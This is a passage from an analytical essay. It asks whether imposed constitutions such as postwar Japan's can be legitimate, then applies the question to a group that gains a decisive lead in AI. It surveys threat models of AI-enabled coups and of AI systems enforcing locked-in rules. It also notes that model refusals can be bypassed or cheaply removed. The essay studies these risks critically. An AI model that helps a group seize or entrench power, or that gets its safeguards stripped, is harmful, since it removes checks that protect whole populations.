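Whether a constitution is legitimate now is a separate question from whether its makers were justified in imposing it, though people often confuse the two. Its legitimacy now depends on whether the people who live under it have good reason to treat it as binding and as their own. Imposing it was an act of coercion, and whether that was justified depends on what the makers knew, what else they could have done and what right they had to do it. Similarly, in contract law, someone who was threatened into signing a contract can make it binding by later accepting it, but this does not make the threat lawful.

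The people of Vaud, in Switzerland, kept the equality with Bern that they had gained under Napoleon, and they had good reason to value it. Few would say that this gave him the right to invade. Bosnia may be the reverse case, in which terms that were defensible when outsiders imposed them later became indefensible. In 1995 the mediators could defend the ethnic seats as part of what it took to end a war, but by 2009 the European Court of Human Rights no longer accepted this as a reason to exclude Jews and Roma.

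Williams provides the best argument for connecting the two questions. His essay "Moral Luck" (1976) imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice, and that nobody could know in advance whether the painter would succeed. An occupier might likewise argue that imposing a constitution was justified because it turned out well. But Williams also thought that the painter, even if he succeeded, might be unable to justify himself to the family he had left. Similarly, a successful occupier may be able to justify the constitution to the people who benefited, but not to those who were harmed.

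Later approval can also be evidence of what people wanted at the time. If a doctor operates on an unconscious patient, the patient's thanks suggest the doctor guessed correctly. But thanks would not excuse a doctor who operated after the patient had refused. Japan in 1946 was somewhere between these cases. The cabinet was reluctant, surveys suggest much of the public liked the constitution's contents, and there was no referendum.

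Cohen argues that an occupier usurps a people's constituent power if it settles their form of government before they can. Even under a less strict rule, a defender of an imposed constitution would have to show that imposing it prevented a serious wrong and that no gentler method would have worked. MacArthur's defenders can point to the danger to the emperor and to the approaching meeting of the Far Eastern Commission. But his government's advisers had told him to order constitutional changes only as a last resort, and Whitney's threat to put the draft to the people implies that MacArthur thought a public appeal was possible. He also could not rely on later acceptance, because only days before ordering the draft he had predicted that a constitution forced on Japan would not last after the troops left.

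### Japan's unused right to amend

Since 1952 the Japanese have been able to amend their constitution without anyone else's permission, but they never have. People with different views of legitimacy will disagree about what this shows.

If a constitution's legitimacy depends strictly on its origin, later acceptance cannot make Japan's constitution legitimate. The power to amend comes from the constitution itself, so neither amending it nor leaving it unamended can provide the founding act that was missing in 1946. This puts some Japanese conservatives in an awkward position. They complain that foreigners imposed the constitution, but they want to amend it by its own procedure, which means accepting its authority. If the imposition had left the constitution without authority, the consistent remedy would be a new constitution and a vote on the whole text.

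People who judge a constitution by its content will care that the right to amend it exists, whether or not anyone uses it. For them, it matters a great deal that MacArthur struck out the clause that would have barred some amendments for ever. Article 9 is harder to account for. Raz based the authority of an old constitution on the practice of a country's institutions, and Japan has had armed forces since 1954 despite that article. On his argument, the constitution that binds the Japanese today may be the one their own governments have reinterpreted, and not quite the text that the Americans wrote. That makes the working constitution more Japanese, but it also means that officials have changed its meaning without asking the voters, which worries Sakaiya.

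Harel and Shinar suggest that Japan chose to abide by its constitution about a decade after the Americans imposed it, and that this gave the constitution some representational legitimacy. But "chose" overstates what happened. The Diet never voted on keeping the text, opponents of revision had enough seats to block any change until the 1990s, and Japan had no referendum law until 2007.

Still, the conditions for meaningful acceptance were better in Japan than almost anywhere else. The occupation had ended, the press was free, and from the 1950s anyone could read how the Americans had written the text. The party that wanted to revise the constitution governed for most of the period, so fear cannot have kept its critics quiet. They made their case for seventy years without persuading enough people that the matter was urgent. This is good evidence that Japan has chosen to keep its constitution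 and that many Japanese regard it as theirs. It does not show that a majority would have chosen this text in 1946, or whether MacArthur had the right to impose it.

People who have never amended their constitution have not necessarily accepted it more fully than people who have. The Germans' own representatives have amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, each time deciding what to change and, by implication, what to keep. If the LDP gets its clause on the Self-Defense Forces through the Diet, the Japanese will vote on their constitution for the first time. The ballot would cover only that clause, but voters would decide directly whether to change the text or keep that part of it as it is.

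## Are the postwar constitutions a precedent for rules written by one group with a decisive lead in AI?

MacArthur could impose a constitution on Japan's cabinet because Japan had lost a war. Some writers on artificial intelligence think one state, one company or a small group inside either could use AI to gain far more power than MacArthur had, over far more people. Whoever did so could then write rules for everyone else, and might cite Japan and West Germany as evidence that imposed rules can turn out well.

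### Who expects a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom calls one possible result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can stop any threat to its supremacy.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect one group to gain a decisive lead. They argue that once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader will improve fastest and a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then use its systems to develop weapons and cyberattacks that disable its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to gain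 this lead first and then offer not to interfere in China's affairs in return for limits on AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies might turn their lead into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Others doubt that any lead would be so decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that spies could steal the leader's models and that rivals might sabotage its work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks a nuclear power could protect its arsenal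 with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. A decisive lead is possible and worth planning for, but nobody can say how likely it is.

The group with the decisive lead might also be a faction within a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the most likely plotters are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy. Today a dictator still needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, but a would-be ruler would need far fewer people if AI could do their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. A faction that used AI to seize its own country would be more like the generals who ruled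 Chile and Myanmar than like MacArthur.

### The case for the precedent

*Trajectories to 2036*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, comes close to making this comparison. In its scenario, war or disaster leaves China or the United States so devastated that it lets the other take the lead in AI. Its examples of countries that found a good non-military role after defeat are Germany, as a co-anchor of the future European Union, and Japan, as an economic power under American protection. But the comparison is about why a defeated state might accept its position, not who should write its constitution. No prominent writer on AI seems to have argued in detail that the postwar constitutions are a precedent, so the case below reconstructs what a defender could say.

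American officers gave the Japanese rights that their own ministers had not offered, and most Japanese came to value the result. The available alternatives were worse. Matsumoto's draft barely changed the Meiji Constitution, and the part of Germany that the Soviet Union occupied became a dictatorship. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. If some group is going to gain a decisive lead in AI anyway, it is better for that group to write decent rules than for it, or a worse group, to write bad ones.

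A group with a decisive lead in AI might improve on the postwar occupiers. MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's constitution hastily and in secret, but a group with no rivals could take years and consult everyone. It could also protect rights for longer. Afghan women lost their constitutional guarantee of equality when foreign troops left, and a permanent enforcer could have prevented that.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that some group will gain a decisive lead anyway. Katzke and Futerman think that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race if each could verify that the others were complying, so governments may be able to agree to avoid such a lead. If they can, a fair comparison has to include a world in which nobody dictates the rules.

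Many imposed constitutions have also failed, but each failure stayed within one country. Afghans could flee to countries with other governments. If a constitution for the whole world failed, nobody could escape it, and no outside power could help replace it.

### What limited the occupiers

The occupation of Japan ended in April 1952, and the Allies lost their veto over amendments to the Basic Law in 1955. American troops stayed in both countries, but the United States could no longer overrule the elected governments. It had reasons to give up that power, because it wanted willing allies against the Soviet Union and ruling foreign countries was expensive. A group with a decisive lead in AI would have no rival to fear, so it would not need allies, and it could keep control cheaply with automated forces. It might still give up control on principle, but it would be under no pressure to do so.

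MacArthur and Clay also had to answer to other people. MacArthur hurried because the Far Eastern Commission was about to meet, and in 1949 the Allied foreign ministers made concessions to the Germans that Clay opposed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mostly doubt that similar pressures would make a state with a decisive lead in AI keep its promises. Other countries can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power over the state that broke it. Voters at home may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gains. Patell and Guest think a state that could prosper without tyranny would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to restrain it.

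Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic about whether the public at home could restrain its leaders. They argue that an AI system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the people who control it unprecedented power over their fellow citizens, and that a race would push them to develop it in secret. Franklin Roosevelt's boast about Haiti could hurt him only because he needed votes, and a leader who controlled such a system might not need them.

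The occupiers also depended on the people they ruled. The Americans needed Japan's ministries, and in Iraq they had to give way to Grand Ayatollah Sistani. If AI systems could run a country's administration and police its streets, a cleric or civil service that refused to cooperate would have much less bargaining power.

The most serious effect is on self-enforcement. In the example of a ruler and two groups of citizens, the groups could stop a breach by resisting together. Suppose the ruler has automated police and can defeat both groups at once. Each group now loses 3 from the breach whatever it does, and 1 more if it resists, so it is better off not resisting even if it is sure that the other will. A shared text that sets out when to act together is then useless, and the constitution lasts only as long as the ruler wants it to.

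People in Japan and West Germany could also change the constitutions written under occupation. The Germans amended theirs, and the Japanese reinterpreted theirs. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could prevent such changes. It would train an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, then give the system control of the police and the army. It would store copies in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of having to rely on the Supreme Court.

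Such a constitution could include an amendment procedure, which the system would enforce as faithfully as everything else. MacArthur made a similar choice when he struck out the clause that would have made some rights unamendable. But if he had kept the clause, the Japanese could still have ignored it or replaced the whole constitution after 1952. People living under MacAskill's enforcer would have no remedy if the drafters chose badly.

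### What later approval would prove

Japan's acceptance of its constitution carries some weight because critics could publish their case and win elections. MacAskill expects that people in a future dictatorship would sincerely endorse their regime because their rulers would have designed them to. He thinks most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. This is speculative, but it is an extreme version of the problem of rulers producing their own approval.

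AI already has some influence on political opinion. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) cites a Washington Post analysis which found that leading models tend to give neutral or left-leaning answers to political questions. According to other researchers it cites, these answers tend to influence users. This influence is much weaker than making people loyal to a constitution, and users today can compare rival models, read newspapers and argue with their neighbours.

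A group with a decisive lead might control the only advanced models and could adjust them to defend its rules. In that case, even very high approval in surveys would be weak evidence that people had freely accepted the constitution. Approval would be better evidence if people could also get information and advice from sources the group did not control.

### Could the holder bind itself?

Defenders of the precedent can answer that a well-meaning holder would limit its own power in advance.

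A group with a decisive lead in AI could give its rules an expiry date. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) proposes something similar on a small scale, with local AI systems whose charters lapse unless the community votes to renew them. Military rulers have sometimes respected such dates, as Pinochet did after losing the 1988 plebiscite. But he could not easily have ignored the result, because the head of the air force publicly conceded defeat before the government did.

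Patell and Guest give two reasons to distrust promises like this one. The first is that the state may not keep its word, because a penalty that would deter it today may look trivial once it has a decisive lead, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. The second is that a state that planned to break its word would make the same promises as an honest one, to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. They are more hopeful about deposits that a state would get back only by keeping its word, although the deposit would have to be worth more to the state than world domination.

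The group with the lead could instead label its rules provisional, as West Germany did with its Basic Law, and include a clause like Article 146 that lets people replace them. The label mattered in West Germany because German politicians had insisted on it and gained the power to act on it. If the leading group chose the label and kept the power, other people would still be unable to replace the rules.

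Ratification by the people governed has a similar weakness, since a vote is a real choice only if people can refuse. Iraq's interim law addressed this by specifying in advance what would follow a rejection. A group with a decisive lead in AI could promise that any country voting no would keep its existing government. The group would then have to tolerate governments it disliked, which would be a good test of whether it took the vote seriously.

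Shared control is the most promising reply. If several governments each had to approve any use of the most powerful systems, they could restrain one another, as Robertson restrained Clay. But shared control would avoid the situation the precedent is supposed to justify, because no single group would have a decisive lead. Governments would also have to set it up before anyone pulled ahead.

Developers might also build limits into AI systems. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave. A system that refused to help with conquest would partly restore the check that soldiers provide when they refuse an order. However, users often find ways around refusals, and anyone with a model's underlying files can remove them cheaply. Other countries would also struggle to verify that no secret system existed.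 Even a successful rule would have risks, because the technique that made respect for sovereignty permanent could do the same for a bad principle.

### The constitutions that AI companies write

Some AI companies already write rules for their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its AI model Claude, and OpenAI maintains a similar document called the Model Spec. McMullan and Frazier explain that developers use these documents to produce training examples, decide which behaviour to reward and evaluate the finished model.

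In Claude's constitution, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and does not just list rules, hoping that a model that understands the reasons will cope better with new situations. OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec so that people can understand and discuss its choices. Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) praises the seriousness of Anthropic's constitution but argues that publishing rules does not give their writers the authority to make them. A team in San Francisco chose the values of a system that people use in dozens of countries. The constitution does not cover some specialised models, and Anthropic has said that models for the American military would not necessarily train on it.

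Abiri, a law professor, objects to the reply that somebody has to decide, because Anthropic has already tried asking the public. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in technology, to ask about a thousand Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Their list overlapped with the company's by only about half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This shows that public drafting is feasible, but a thousand Americans, like the company, cannot speak for users in other countries. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri proposes that the public in each jurisdiction help write a constitution for all the leading models used there.

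Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, make a similar proposal for publicly funded national models, using Denmark as their example. They would keep dissenting wordings in the text beside the majority's, so that a later revision could adopt them. They admit that whoever designs the process makes important choices before anyone has authorised them, a problem that theories of constituent power also face.

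Government control has its own dangers. McMullan and Frazier argue that American laws dictating the values in these documents would often violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They think the government can still require companies to publish the documents, and can refuse to buy models that do not meet its specifications.

Whether the companies' rules are imposed depends on whether people can refuse them. Stanger thinks they cannot, partly because users who switch to another company have to leave behind the history that made the system useful to them. She would let people take that history with them, and thinks the ability to leave separates a citizen from a subject. Switching is a real burden, but a tiny one compared with what Japan's cabinet risked in 1946. Refusing is harder for people whose employer or government uses a model to make decisions about them. If one company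 ever gained a decisive lead, nobody could escape its rules by choosing a competitor.
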